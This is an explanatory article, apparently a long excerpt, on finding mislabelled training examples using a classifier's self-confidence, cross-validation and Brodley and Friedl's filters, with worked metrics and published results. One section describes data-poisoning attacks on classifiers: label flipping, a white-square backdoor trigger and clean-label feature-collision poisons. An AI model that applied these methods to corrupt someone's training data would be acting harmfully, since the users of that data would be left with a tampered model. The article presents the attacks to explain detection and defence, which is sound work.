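# Finding mislabelled training examples from a model's predictions, and using the same test against poisoned labels

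## Wrong labels, poisoned labels and what a classifier does with them

In supervised machine learning, a program called a classifier learns to sort inputs, such as photographs, into categories. It trains on a labelled dataset, in which each input is paired with a label that names its category. Some of the labels are usually wrong because people make mistakes, and an attacker who has access to the labels may also change them on purpose. Checking tens of thousands of examples by hand is too expensive for most projects, so researchers have built detectors that use a trained classifier to pick out the labels most worth checking.

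The training set of Fashion-MNIST, a standard research dataset, holds 60,000 small grey pictures of clothing in ten classes, including pullover, dress, coat and shirt. Picture number 42018 is labelled "pullover", but Müller and Markert (2019), in *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets*, judged that it shows a dress. Its given label, the one it carries in the dataset, right or wrong, is "pullover", and its true label, the one it should carry, is "dress".

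*Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier's output as a list of confidences, one for each class. The classifier predicts the class with the highest confidence. Suppose picture 42018 is labelled "pullover", and the classifier gives 0.90 for dress, 0.06 for shirt, 0.02 for pullover and 0.02 for the other seven classes together (the numbers are invented but realistic). It then predicts "dress". Its probability for the given label, called the example's self-confidence, is only 0.02, which is low enough to be a reason to look at the picture again.

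### Three kinds of accidental error

Frénay and Kabán (2014), in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise*, list ordinary causes of wrong labels: poor or insufficient information, mistakes by experts, categories on which experts disagree, and faults in communication or encoding. They cite estimates that encoding errors alone affect around five percent of entries in real databases. They also sort label errors, or label noise, into three kinds by what the chance of an error depends on.

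Label noise is "completely at random" when the chance of an error depends on neither the example's features nor its true class. An annotator whose hand slips is as likely to label a pullover "sneaker" as "coat". With K classes and an error rate of δ, a label stays correct with probability 1 − δ and changes to each wrong class with probability δ/(K − 1).

Noise "at random", despite its name, depends on the true class. Müller and Markert's example is a labeller who confuses lions with leopards but never lions with trees. A table with one row for each true class and one column for each given label describes this kind of noise completely. Each cell holds the probability that an example of that class receives that label.

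Noise "not at random" also depends on the input, so a single table can't describe it. In Müller and Markert's example, the labeller mistakes only big yellowish cats for lions and labels black cats correctly. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of diagnosis from medical images, where the quality and difficulty of each image determine how likely its label is to be right.

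Slips of the hand are easier to detect than errors on ambiguous pictures. Slips mostly occur on pictures that are easy to recognise, where a classifier should give the wrong label a low probability. On ambiguous pictures, the classifier may well make the same mistake as the person who labelled them. Chibane and colleagues likewise expect random slips in crowd labelling to be easy to fix and errors on hard examples to be difficult.

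Any such method can also tolerate only a limited amount of noise. In the 2026 paper on information transfer, the two error rates in a two-class problem must add up to less than one. Suppose labellers call 60% of shirts "dress" and 50% of dresses "shirt". The label "dress" is then more common among shirts (60%) than among dresses (50%), so a classifier that learned these labels faithfully would swap the two classes.

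In 2014, Frénay and Kabán considered it an open question which kind of label error is most common in practice. Few datasets come with a list of their real errors, so most experimenters add their own, usually completely at random. Chibane and colleagues instead used crude labelling rules, such as counting a film review as positive if it contains the word "pleasant", arguing that the resulting errors resemble real ones more closely than random flips do. A detector therefore probably scores higher on random flips than it would on real errors.

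### Memorisation

Training adjusts a classifier until it gives the training labels high probability, whether or not those labels are right. Early in training, wrong labels usually do little harm. Thousands of correctly labelled dresses push the model towards features that dresses share, and picture 42018 has those features too, so the model gives "dress" a high probability there despite the label. A large neural network can go on to fit the exceptions one at a time. Memorisation means fitting a training example's label, even a wrong one, so closely that the model predicts it.

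In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, Baygorrea and Gomes (2026) measured how a network shifts from predicting the true labels of mislabelled examples to repeating the wrong ones. They trained a network of about 670,000 parameters on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, after replacing 20% of the labels with a random wrong digit. After five passes through the data, the network still predicted the true digit for 96.3% of the mislabelled images. It repeated half of the wrong labels by about the 18th pass and 97.9% by the 200th. Accuracy on fresh test images peaked at 97.3% around the sixth pass and ended at 85.5%.

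Simply comparing predictions with the given labels would have exposed nearly every error at the fifth pass, but about one in fifty at the 200th. Müller and Markert warn that their own detector can fail in the same way, because a classifier that merely "remembers" its training examples cannot be used to identify which of them deviate from the rest.

Early in training, a network is surprisingly robust to wrong labels if the errors are scattered across classes. With 80% of the labels wrong, Baygorrea and Gomes's network still gave the true digit for 82.8% of the mislabelled images at the fifth pass. When the errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong digits, each wrong digit accounts for just under 9% of the labels in a class, so the true label, at 20%, is still the most common. If the errors all gave the same wrong label, they would outnumber the true label once they made up more than half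 of the class.

A model can leave this useful phase and still score well on test data. *Reason to Rote* (2025) trained models on additions, some of them labelled with a wrong sum, such as 7143 instead of 5485 for 3012 + 2473. By training step 4,000 the models gave the correct sum for nearly all of the mislabelled additions, although the training data never contained it. By the end they reproduced the wrong sums almost perfectly and were still nearly perfect on new additions. Such a model is useless for checking its own training labels. A model's prediction helps to check a label only if the model has not fitted that label, which is why many detectors use cross-validation. They split the data into parts and predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.

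Networks don't always learn the right labels first. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports that in small networks trained on modular arithmetic and on MNIST, accuracy rose earlier on the wrong labels than on the right ones. Those networks used full-batch training, in which every update draws on the entire dataset. Baygorrea and Gomes used batches of 256 images, which is closer to common practice, so the result looks more like an exception than a refutation. Still, stopping training early is not guaranteed to keep a network from learning the wrong labels.

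### Labels changed on purpose

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of training data to change what the trained model does. An attacker can often do this without access to the inputs. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, point to crowd-sourcing platforms, where anonymous workers label images for a small fee. Honest workers' labels are noisy too, so a colluding group can hide among them. Attackers can also go through companies that supply or label data for others, and Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, attribute the exposure to the growing automation and outsourcing of this work. In knowledge distillation, the labeller is itself a model. A developer trains a "student" model on clean images and uses the predictions of an existing "teacher" model as the labels, so anyone who has tampered with the teacher can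 influence all of them. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, observe that crowd-sourcing and distillation both give an outsider control of the labels but not of the inputs.

Attackers differ in what they want. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, distinguish three goals:

- An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy in general, to make it less usable.
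- A targeted attack causes errors on chosen inputs and leaves the rest alone. In the version that *GShield* (2025) studies, participants in a shared training scheme relabel every example of one class as another. Applied to Fashion-MNIST, the finished model might read dresses as shirts while its overall accuracy hardly moves. The target can be much narrower: Goldblum and colleagues cite an attack on how a speech recogniser hears one person say one digit.
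- A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's answer whenever a chosen pattern, the trigger, is present. On ordinary inputs the model behaves normally.

Attacks also differ in what they change. Label flipping changes labels but not inputs, and it can serve any of these goals. Jha and colleagues built a backdoor, FLIP, by flipping labels alone. A backdoor attack usually changes both the input and the label. For example, the attacker adds a small white square to a picture of a sneaker and relabels it "coat", so that the model learns to associate the square with coats.

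A clean-label poison is an altered input whose label looks correct to a person. Suppose an attacker wants a model to classify a particular picture of a dress as a shirt. In one design that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker slightly changes the pixels in training pictures of shirts until the model's internal representation of them is close to its representation of the dress. The method penalizes changes that move the pictures too far from the originals, so anyone checking the data still sees a shirt labelled "shirt".

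A flipped label is wrong, and so is the label on the stamped sneaker, since the picture still shows a sneaker. The given label of a clean-label poison matches its true label, so a detector of wrong labels has no error to find.

### How much damage random flips do

The simplest label attack picks examples at random and gives each a random wrong label. Apart from the motive, this is the same as noise completely at random. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, measured its effect on classifiers trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, using 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each. They compared a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees, with two linear models, logistic regression and a linear support vector machine (SVM), which score each class by a weighted sum of the pixels.

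| Dataset | Classifier | Accuracy, clean labels | Points lost, 5% flipped | 10% flipped | 20% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logistic regression | 90.05% | 2.40 | 4.15 | 7.05 |
| MNIST | Linear SVM | 84.00% | 2.75 | 3.55 | 4.95 |
| MNIST | Random forest | 94.75% | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Logistic regression | 82.95% | 1.90 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Linear SVM | 76.65% | 5.15 | 6.60 | 6.00 |
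| Fashion-MNIST | Random forest | 84.55% | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the linear models lost between 5 and 7 points of accuracy and the forest lost less than one. Khan and Abusaqer ran everything with a single random seed, and with 2,000 test images each measured accuracy has a sampling error of roughly half a point to one point. The forest's losses are too small to distinguish from that error, and the linear SVM's apparent recovery between 10% and 20% on Fashion-MNIST is probably noise. The gap between the linear models and the forest is too large and consistent to dismiss. The forest probably loses less because each tree sees a different random sample of the data, so the other trees tend to outvote one that has fitted a wrong label. Khan and Abusaqer warn against concluding that random forests resist poisoning in general.

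The training procedure matters as well as the type of model. With 20% wrong labels, the network in Baygorrea and Gomes's experiment lost about 1 point of test accuracy at its peak and 13 points after it had memorised the wrong labels. The pattern of the errors also matters. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (2025) cites losses of up to about 20% in test accuracy from 20% noise when the errors depend on the class. Models that tolerate uniform errors may not withstand this kind of noise.

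Accuracy is a poor way to detect a backdoor. When Khan and Abusaqer planted one in the same classifiers, using a white square of 3 by 3 pixels as the trigger, accuracy on clean MNIST images never fell by more than 1.15 points. The trigger worked on at least 96.67% of the stamped test images in every condition they tried. It worked on all of them for the random forest on MNIST, which random label flips had barely affected.

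### Measuring a detector

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 examples, 30 of them mislabelled. A detector flags 40 examples, and a reviewer finds that 24 of those are mislabelled. The other 16 have correct labels, so they are false positives. The 6 wrong labels that the detector missed are false negatives. Precision is the share of flagged examples that are mislabelled, here 24/40 or 0.60. Recall is the share of mislabelled examples that the detector flagged, here 24/30 or 0.80. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a detector that flagged nothing would be 97% accurate.

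Müller and Markert let the user decide how many examples are flagged by stating what fraction of the data they are willing to review. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong. If the reviewer checks only the 10 most suspicious examples and 8 are mislabelled, precision is 0.80, more than 26 times the 0.03 expected from random picking, but recall is only 8/30, or 0.27. If the reviewer checks 30 examples, precision and recall are equal, because both are the number of wrong labels found divided by 30.

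Two other measures avoid the choice by scoring the whole ranking from most to least suspicious. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label ranks above a randomly chosen right one. A random ranking scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the average of the precision at each wrong label as the reviewer works down the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.03 here, the share of wrong labels in the data.

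AUROC and AUPRC can favour different detectors when errors are rare. Suppose 30 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a detector ranks 50 correct labels first and all 30 wrong ones directly after them. Every wrong label ranks above 920 of the 970 correct ones, so AUROC is 0.95, but AUPRC is only 0.22. A second detector ranks 27 wrong labels first and the other 3 last. Its AUROC is lower, at 0.90, but its AUPRC is much higher, also at 0.90. A reviewer with time to check 30 examples would find 27 errors with the second detector and none with the first.

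Ties at the top of a ranking can have a similar effect. One of the detectors that Dey and Islam tested counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours carry a different label, so it can produce only 21 distinct scores. In one of their datasets, with 1,500 flipped labels among 50,000 images (again 3%), 396 images shared the maximum score. These are the images a reviewer would check first, and they were ranked in dataset order. Dey and Islam give this as one reason the neighbour count and a finer-grained score differed more in AUPRC than in AUROC.

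## Scoring each example by the probability the model gives its label

A detector scores each example to rank them from most to least suspicious. The simplest score is self-confidence, the probability the model gives the example's label. *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) takes the term from Northcutt and colleagues, whose method, confident learning, adds a separate threshold for each class. Müller and Markert used the same score in 2019, without the name or the thresholds. Their tool sorts the examples by this score and gives the lowest ones to a person to check.

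Self-confidence gives more information than checking whether the predicted class matches the given label. For example, the classifier might give a second picture labelled "pullover" a probability of 0.35 for coat and 0.30 for pullover. The prediction differs from the label, as it does for the dress in picture 42018, but the two probabilities are close, so a reviewer should check the dress first.

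### Why an improbable label is suspect

If most of the labels are right, and a model trained on them learns what the examples of a class have in common rather than the individual errors, then a label that the model gives a very low probability is probably wrong.

Müller and Markert assume that only a small share of the labels are wrong, since otherwise a person might as well check everything. The method can still fail when the overall error rate is low, because errors can concentrate in one kind of example. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, reviewed all 400,000 pages of the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents into 16 categories. They found about 10.5% of the labels wrong, but the rate ranged from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. Suppose annotators had filed most fax cover sheets under "letter". A model trained on their labels would give that wrong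 label a high probability, and the few correctly filed sheets would look like the errors.

Test accuracy would not expose the problem. *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) points out that if one procedure labelled all the data, the test examples contain the same systematic errors as the training examples. High test accuracy may then only mean that the model has learned those errors well.

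The premise about learning fails when the model memorises its training labels or learns too little. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, warn that detectors of this type may fail when the model can find almost no regularity in the data. Such a model has no good basis for giving one label a lower probability than another.

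Even when most labels are correct and the model is good, a correctly labelled example can be an exception to the general pattern. Twenty Newsgroups is a collection of online messages, each labelled with the discussion group in which it appeared. Müller and Markert's tool flagged a message from the medical group sci.med that explains the difference between atheism and agnosticism. The label is correct by definition, but a classifier that reads only the text is likely to reject it. Brodley and Friedl thought the main danger of removing flagged examples automatically was that such exceptions would be removed along with the errors.

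Sometimes it isn't clear what counts as a wrong label. George and colleagues imagine an input that belongs to one class with probability 99% and to another with probability 1%. An example with the rarer label may be an accurate record of an unusual case. They call a label wrong if its true probability, given the input, is below some threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the unusual case counts as mislabelled. They accept this because they mainly want to predict common cases well, but they say the definition may not suit work on under-represented groups.

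The number of similar examples also matters. If a model has seen many and nearly all belong to one class, a different label stands out. If there are many but they are split evenly between two classes, neither label should count as an error. If there are only a few and their labels differ, George and colleagues see no way to tell from the data alone whether one of the examples is mislabelled or is rare and useful.

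Scoring by raw confidence is especially likely to flag correct labels in small classes. Chibane and colleagues built a toy dataset of two crescent-shaped clouds of points, one with 90% of the points and the other with 10%, and put five wrong labels in each. A detector that used the model's raw confidences gave its lowest scores to points in the small class, including correctly labelled ones. After the researchers calibrated the model by adjusting its confidences to match how often each class is correct, the detector flagged points from both classes.

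How probable is it, then, that a label with a very low score is wrong? Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, gives a formula that makes the answer easier to think about:

precision = error rate × recall ÷ share of examples flagged

In a dataset of N examples, the detector flags N × share flagged examples, and N × error rate × recall of those have wrong labels. The fraction of flagged examples with wrong labels is therefore error rate × recall / share flagged. By this measure, the same detector will look worse on a cleaner dataset because there are fewer errors to find.

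Guo tested the idea on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Human annotators had relabelled these images from scratch, and by their judgement 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. Guo averaged the probabilities that 66 classifiers gave to each original label and took the 3.8% of images with the lowest averages. Of these, 58% had a wrong label, about five times the overall rate, which works out to roughly a fifth of all the errors.

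Guo also looked at the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, a group the same size as the lowest-ranked group and largely overlapping with it. Of these images, 61% had wrong labels, 26% had correct labels but showed several labelled objects, and 13% had correct labels and showed a single object. So an ImageNet label with a very low score is probably wrong, but about two in five of the labels in this group were correct.

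### From a dataset to a list for review

Müller and Markert designed their tool for people who know their data but not machine learning. The user supplies only a labelled dataset and a fraction α, the share of the examples they are willing to review.

It first puts the inputs into a form that a neural network can use. It rescales each column of numerical data to run from 0 to 1. For images, it shifts and scales the values at each pixel position so that they have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the dataset. For text, it replaces each word with a list of 300 numbers from an existing word embedding, in which words with related meanings have similar lists. It then adds up the lists, which loses the order of the words.

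The tool then selects a network based on the type of data. For numerical data and text, it uses an ordinary feed-forward network, whose size it chooses by trying several. For images, it uses a convolutional network, which detects small local patterns. To save time, this network has a fixed design of four convolutional layers followed by three ordinary ones. Müller and Markert also tried extracting image features with ResNet50, a much larger existing network, but precision and recall were worse.

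The network trains on the dataset under review, and the trained network then classifies the same examples again. To read off the self-confidence, the tool writes each given label as a vector y with one entry per class, 1 for the given class and 0 for all the others. The network's output is a vector ỹ of the same length that holds the predicted probabilities. The tool computes their inner product:

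⟨y, ỹ⟩ = y₁ỹ₁ + y₂ỹ₂ + … + y_Cỹ_C

Here C is the number of classes. All the terms are zero except the one for the given class, so the sum is the probability of the given label. For picture 42018, with the invented probabilities from the previous section, the sum is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02.

Finally, the tool sorts the examples from the lowest score to the highest and returns the first αN. For the 60,000 pictures in Fashion-MNIST and α = 0.003, it returns 180. A user who doesn't want to fix a number in advance can set α to 1 and work down the list until time or money runs out. The tool has no cut-off on the score, so with these settings it returns 180 pictures even if every label is correct. This matters less when a person makes the final decision than when a program deletes the flagged examples, as in the poisoning defence that Müller, Roschmann and Böttinger (2021) later built on the same score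 in *Defending Against Adversarial Denial-of-Service Data Poisoning Attacks*.

Ranking examples by self-confidence gives the same order as ranking them by training loss, the quantity minimized during training. The usual loss for an example is the negative logarithm of its self-confidence, so a self-confidence of 0.02 gives a loss of about 3.9 and 0.90 gives about 0.1. Müller and Markert's list therefore contains the examples that the network has fitted worst. Chibane and colleagues call this score Small Loss in their comparison of detectors.

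### Holding back memorisation

These predictions are in-sample, so the network has already trained on the picture with the label "pullover" when it scores that label. The scoring step does not correct for memorisation, so Müller and Markert rely on three measures to limit it during training.

- **Dropout** switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step, which makes it harder for a few units to store a single example. The image network uses rates of 25% and 50%.
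- **Tuning** applies to numerical data and text. The tool compares 24 combinations of depth, width and dropout rate by three-fold cross-validation and keeps the one that predicts held-out examples best. It uses cross-validation only to choose the network, and not to produce the scores.
- **Early stopping** ends the training when performance on validation examples no longer improves. The tool waits for 15 rounds without a gain of at least 0.005.

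Müller and Markert also set a high learning rate of 0.01, so that training takes large steps, and give more weight to examples from small classes.

*A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017) had already given this approach some support by reporting that regularisation, which includes dropout, can hinder memorisation without preventing a network from learning real data.

Baygorrea and Gomes later ranked the digits in MNIST by training loss, averaged over the first ten passes through the data. The ranking's AUROC was 0.999 with 20% of the labels wrong and 0.977 with 80% wrong. Averaging over the first 50 passes, by which time the network had memorised many of the wrong labels, hardly changed the result at 20% (0.998) but lowered it to 0.722 at 80%. In-sample ranking thus seems fairly tolerant of memorisation when errors are scarce, at least for simple images with random errors.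 The averages include the early passes, though, so they give little evidence about a ranking taken only at the end of a long training run.

Early stopping works here only if validation accuracy stops improving before the network memorises the wrong labels. Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 7,000 images, 1,400 of which were cars randomly labelled "cat" or "dog". Small or shallow networks got worse at recognising new cats and dogs as they fitted the cars, but the larger and deeper convolutional networks reached their best accuracy only after fitting every random label. A user who stopped such a network at its best validation accuracy would not find the cars by looking for low self-confidence.

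Müller and Markert used small networks, so this result casts little doubt on their figures. But it is a reason not to expect the same safeguards to work with a larger network.

### Results with planted errors

To test the tool, Müller and Markert took 29 datasets of images, text and numbers, counting five versions of CIFAR-100 separately. They changed 3% of the labels in each and checked how many of the changed labels the tool returned, averaging over five runs. Mean precision was 0.84 when reviewing 1% of the data, 0.77 at 2% and 0.68 at 3%. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 300 wrong labels, these averages would mean:

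| Examples reviewed | Wrong labels found | Correct labels checked for nothing | Wrong labels missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 84 | 16 | 216 |
| 200 (2%) | 154 | 46 | 146 |
| 300 (3%) | 204 | 96 | 96 |

A reviewer who picked examples at random would find about 3 errors per hundred. With the tool, the reviewer finds 84 errors in the first hundred examples, 70 in the second and 50 in the third before stopping.

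The 216 errors at 1% were missed mostly because checking stopped so soon. A person who checks 100 examples can find at most 100 of the 300 errors, so recall cannot exceed one third even with a perfect ranking. The mean recall Müller and Markert report, 0.27, is slightly below the 84/300 = 0.28 in the table, partly because 1% of a very small dataset is a single example. In the iris dataset, which has 150 flowers, the tool returned one example, which was mislabelled, so it found one of the four errors.

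The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Type | Precision at 1% | At 2% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Images | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Images | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-100, random flips | Images | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| SMS spam | Text | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| IMDb film reviews | Text | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-100, flips between similar classes | Images | 0.43 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
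| Credit card default | Numbers | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.18 |

MNIST comes close to the ideal case for the method, with random errors on digits that are mostly easy to recognise.

Müller and Markert tested two kinds of label error on CIFAR-100, a set of 50,000 small colour photographs in 100 classes. In one test they drew the wrong labels from all the classes, so a bridge might become an "apple". In the other they drew them only from the same group of related classes, so a rose might become a "tulip". Both tests used the same network design and a 3% error rate. A review of 500 pictures finds 470 errors with the random labels (precision 0.94) and 215 with the related ones (0.43). The second figure is lower probably because a network shown a rose also gives "tulip" a fair probability, so the wrong label no longer ranks below the correct labels of odd or blurred pictures. People are also more likely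 to confuse roses with tulips than bridges with apples, so 0.43 is the more relevant figure for human error, and it is still 14 times better than picking at random.

In the credit card dataset, the task is to predict whether a client will default from 23 facts about them. Reviewing the 300 lowest-scoring of the 30,000 clients would turn up 54 of the 900 planted errors and 246 correct labels. Some clients with good records default and some with bad records pay, so the model often gives correct labels a low probability. Precision is also about the same whether 1% or 3% of the clients are reviewed, which suggests that the lowest scores are no more reliable than slightly higher ones. George and colleagues describe this situation, in which the input does not determine the class. A better network could probably help only to a limited extent.

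In Müller and Markert's tests with randomly flipped labels, their tool was more precise on images than on text. At 1%, precision was between 0.92 and 1.00 on the five full image datasets and between 0.66 and 0.85 on the four text datasets. Adding up word vectors may lose too much of the meaning, or the texts may be more ambiguous. Either way, these figures don't fully support their conclusion that the tool works equally well on images, text and numbers.

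All the precision figures are also slightly too low, because Müller and Markert treated the original labels as correct. If the tool found a real error in those labels, they counted it as a false positive.

### Results on unaltered data

Müller and Markert also ran the tool on the original datasets, without planting any errors, and checked the lowest-ranked 0.3% themselves. When in doubt, they kept the given label. They judged 64 of the 180 flagged pictures in Fashion-MNIST (36%) and 7 of the 150 in CIFAR-100 (5%) to be mislabelled.

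The Fashion-MNIST result shows that the method can find real errors in a dataset that many researchers had already used. The exact share is less certain, because Müller and Markert knew that the tool had flagged every picture they looked at, which may have made them more likely to see a mistake. Several of their corrections also move a picture between "shirt" and a similar class they call "top/shirt", which are hard to tell apart, and for a few pictures they rejected the given label without choosing another.

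The low figure for CIFAR-100 may reflect how few labels were wrong rather than a failure of the tool. If only 50 of the 50,000 labels were wrong, at most a third of a list of 150 could be errors. Müller and Markert took the result as a sign that the dataset is labelled quite accurately. The tool had found random flips in CIFAR-100 with a precision of 0.94, so blatant errors would probably have risen to the top of the list, and there can't have been many of them. The result is weaker evidence about confusions between similar classes, which the tool had been much worse at finding. Müller and Markert checked only the flagged pictures, so their review gives no estimate of how many errors remained.

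The list of flagged examples can also change between runs. Müller and Markert's published code, *LabelFix*, comes with a warning that training uses random numbers, so a second run may flag different examples.

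## Cross-validation and predictions on held-out examples

A network that has trained on picture 42018 with the label "pullover" may repeat that label when it classifies the picture. Cross-validation avoids this by using a network that hasn't trained on the picture. Four-fold cross-validation splits the 60,000 training pictures of Fashion-MNIST into four folds of 15,000 and trains four networks, each on the 45,000 pictures outside a different fold. Each network then predicts the labels of the fold it didn't train on, so every picture gets one out-of-sample prediction.

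Müller and Markert, by contrast, use cross-validation only to choose a network, and their scores are in-sample. So a detector's description may mention cross-validation even though the model was trained on every label it scores.

### Brodley and Friedl's filter

Brodley and Friedl used held-out predictions to remove wrong labels in 1999. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the training data into folds. They used four.
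2. Train several different learning algorithms on all the folds but one.
3. Let each resulting classifier predict the examples in the remaining fold, and tag an example as mislabelled if the prediction differs from its given label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every example has a verdict from every algorithm, then remove the examples that enough of the algorithms have tagged.
5. Train the final classifier on the remaining examples.

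They used three algorithms: a decision tree, a nearest-neighbour classifier (which copies the label of the most similar training example) and a linear model. They combined algorithms because a single one may reject a correct label if it can't represent the pattern behind it. A label is more likely to be wrong if several different algorithms reject it. A majority filter removes an example if more than half of the classifiers reject its label, and a consensus filter removes it only if all of them do.

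Such a filter can discard a correct label or keep a wrong one. Let p be the probability that a single classifier tags a correct label, and q the probability that it fails to tag a wrong one. If there are m classifiers, all with the same p and q, and they err independently, then:

- a majority filter discards a correct label with probability Σ C(m, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵐ⁻ʲ, summed over every j greater than m/2, and keeps a wrong one with the same probability with q in place of p;
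- a consensus filter discards a correct label with probability pᵐ and keeps a wrong one with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᵐ.

Here C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j classifiers out of m. Take three classifiers that each err 20% of the time in both directions. The majority is wrong if exactly two of them err (3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096) or all three do (0.2³ = 0.008), which makes 10.4% for both kinds of mistake. The consensus filter discards only 0.8% of the correct labels, but it keeps a wrong label whenever even one classifier misses it, which happens 1 − 0.8³ = 48.8% of the time. In a dataset of 10,000 examples with 300 wrong labels, this would mean:

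| Filter | Correct labels discarded | Wrong labels kept | Share of removed examples that are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1,940 | 60 | 11% |
| Majority of three | 1,009 | 31 | 21% |
| Consensus of three | 78 | 146 | 66% |

Real classifiers don't make errors independently, because some examples are hard for all of them. If all three were wrong on the same examples, voting would be no more accurate than using any one of them.

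Brodley and Friedl tested the filters on five datasets: land cover, credit card approvals, two sets of outdoor scenes and fire severity. They asked experts which classes people would confuse and swapped labels only between those classes. In each of ten runs, they corrupted the training labels, filtered them, and measured accuracy on a held-out tenth of the data with uncorrupted labels.

The land-cover data describe 3,398 places on Earth by their latitude and twelve monthly satellite measurements of vegetation. The task is to assign each place to one of eleven classes, such as grassland or wooded grassland. The accuracies below are for the nearest-neighbour classifier.

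| Training labels corrupted | Accuracy, no filter | Accuracy, majority | Accuracy, consensus | Correct labels discarded (majority / consensus) | Wrong labels kept (majority / consensus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87.3% | 87.2% | 87.5% | – | – |
| 3.5% | 84.2% | 87.3% | 87.4% | 16% / 6% | 5% / 14% |
| 14.2% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 82.8% | 20% / 7% | 18% / 42% |
| 29.4% | 67.3% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 29% / 10% | 37% / 66% |

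With 3.5% of the labels corrupted, the majority filter removed 569 of the 3,063 training examples and caught 101 of the 106 planted errors. The other 468 examples it removed were correctly labelled, as far as anyone knew, yet accuracy returned to its level on clean data. At the higher error rates, the majority filter gave better accuracy than the consensus filter, although it discarded about three times as many correct labels. On these data, keeping a wrong label did more harm than discarding a correct one. Brodley and Friedl recommend the majority filter when data are plentiful and the consensus filter when they are scarce.

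The classifiers' mistakes overlapped. At 3.5%, the nearest-neighbour filter alone discarded 18% of the correct labels. Three independent classifiers that each discarded 18% would agree on discarding only 0.6%, but the consensus filter discarded 6%.

Combining the three algorithms in the final classifier was not a substitute for filtering the training data. With 14.2% of the labels corrupted, a majority vote of the three trained on unfiltered data was 80.1% accurate, while nearest-neighbour alone was 85.0% accurate after majority filtering.

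On the fire data, filtering raised accuracy by removing almost every example of a fire. The task was to use ten measurements, mostly of the weather, to predict the severity of a day's bush fires on a scale from 1 (no fire) to 8. Before Brodley and Friedl had added any label errors, the majority filter cut the number of days with fire in the training set from 972 to 49. A decision tree's accuracy then rose from 62.0% to 70.6%, because a model that nearly always predicts "no fire" is right on about 70% of days. Accuracy alone would have made the filter look successful. Brodley and Friedl suspect that the measurements were too weak to separate the grades of severity, or that the grades were too subjective.

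### Predictions from a network that has fitted its labels

People usually use cross-validation to estimate how well a model will do on new data. *Annotation Error Detection* (2022), a comparison of 18 methods for finding errors in text datasets, points out that this reason doesn't apply to error detection, since nobody will use the models afterwards. It therefore tested whether detectors need cross-validation by training one model on all the data and using it to predict the labels of the same data.

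The simplest detector flags every example whose predicted class differs from its label. Without cross-validation, its recall fell by 0.32 on questions about air travel, by 0.64 on film reviews and by 0.82 on single sentences from film reviews. Precision rose on all three, by 0.19 to 0.78. A model that has fitted most of its labels predicts a different class for only a few examples, and the labels on those few are more likely to be wrong. *Annotation Error Detection* recommends cross-validation unless precision matters more than recall.

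When a large network trains for long enough, comparing its predictions with the labels can miss almost every error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, trained two image networks for 40 passes on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes, and on CIFAR-100. Both networks had already learned general visual features from a larger collection. Human annotators had supplied the labels, about 40% of which were wrong. By the end, the networks predicted 99–100% of the wrong labels, so the comparison found at most 1% of the errors. After two passes, it had flagged 39.5% of a CIFAR-10 sample in which 39.4% of the labels were wrong.

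Ranking by self-confidence holds up better than this comparison, because a network that has fitted a wrong label may still give it a slightly lower probability than a correct one. On the same CIFAR-10 labels, the ranking's AUROC fell from 0.980 after two passes to 0.757 after 40. A ranking taken only at the end of a long run therefore keeps some information about which labels are wrong, but it is much worse than one taken early. Baygorrea and Gomes's averages over many passes had left this question open.

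### Reading the gradients of a finished model

Cross-validation requires new training runs, and someone who takes over a finished model may not know how it was trained. Li and colleagues propose a test that needs only the finished model and its labelled training data.

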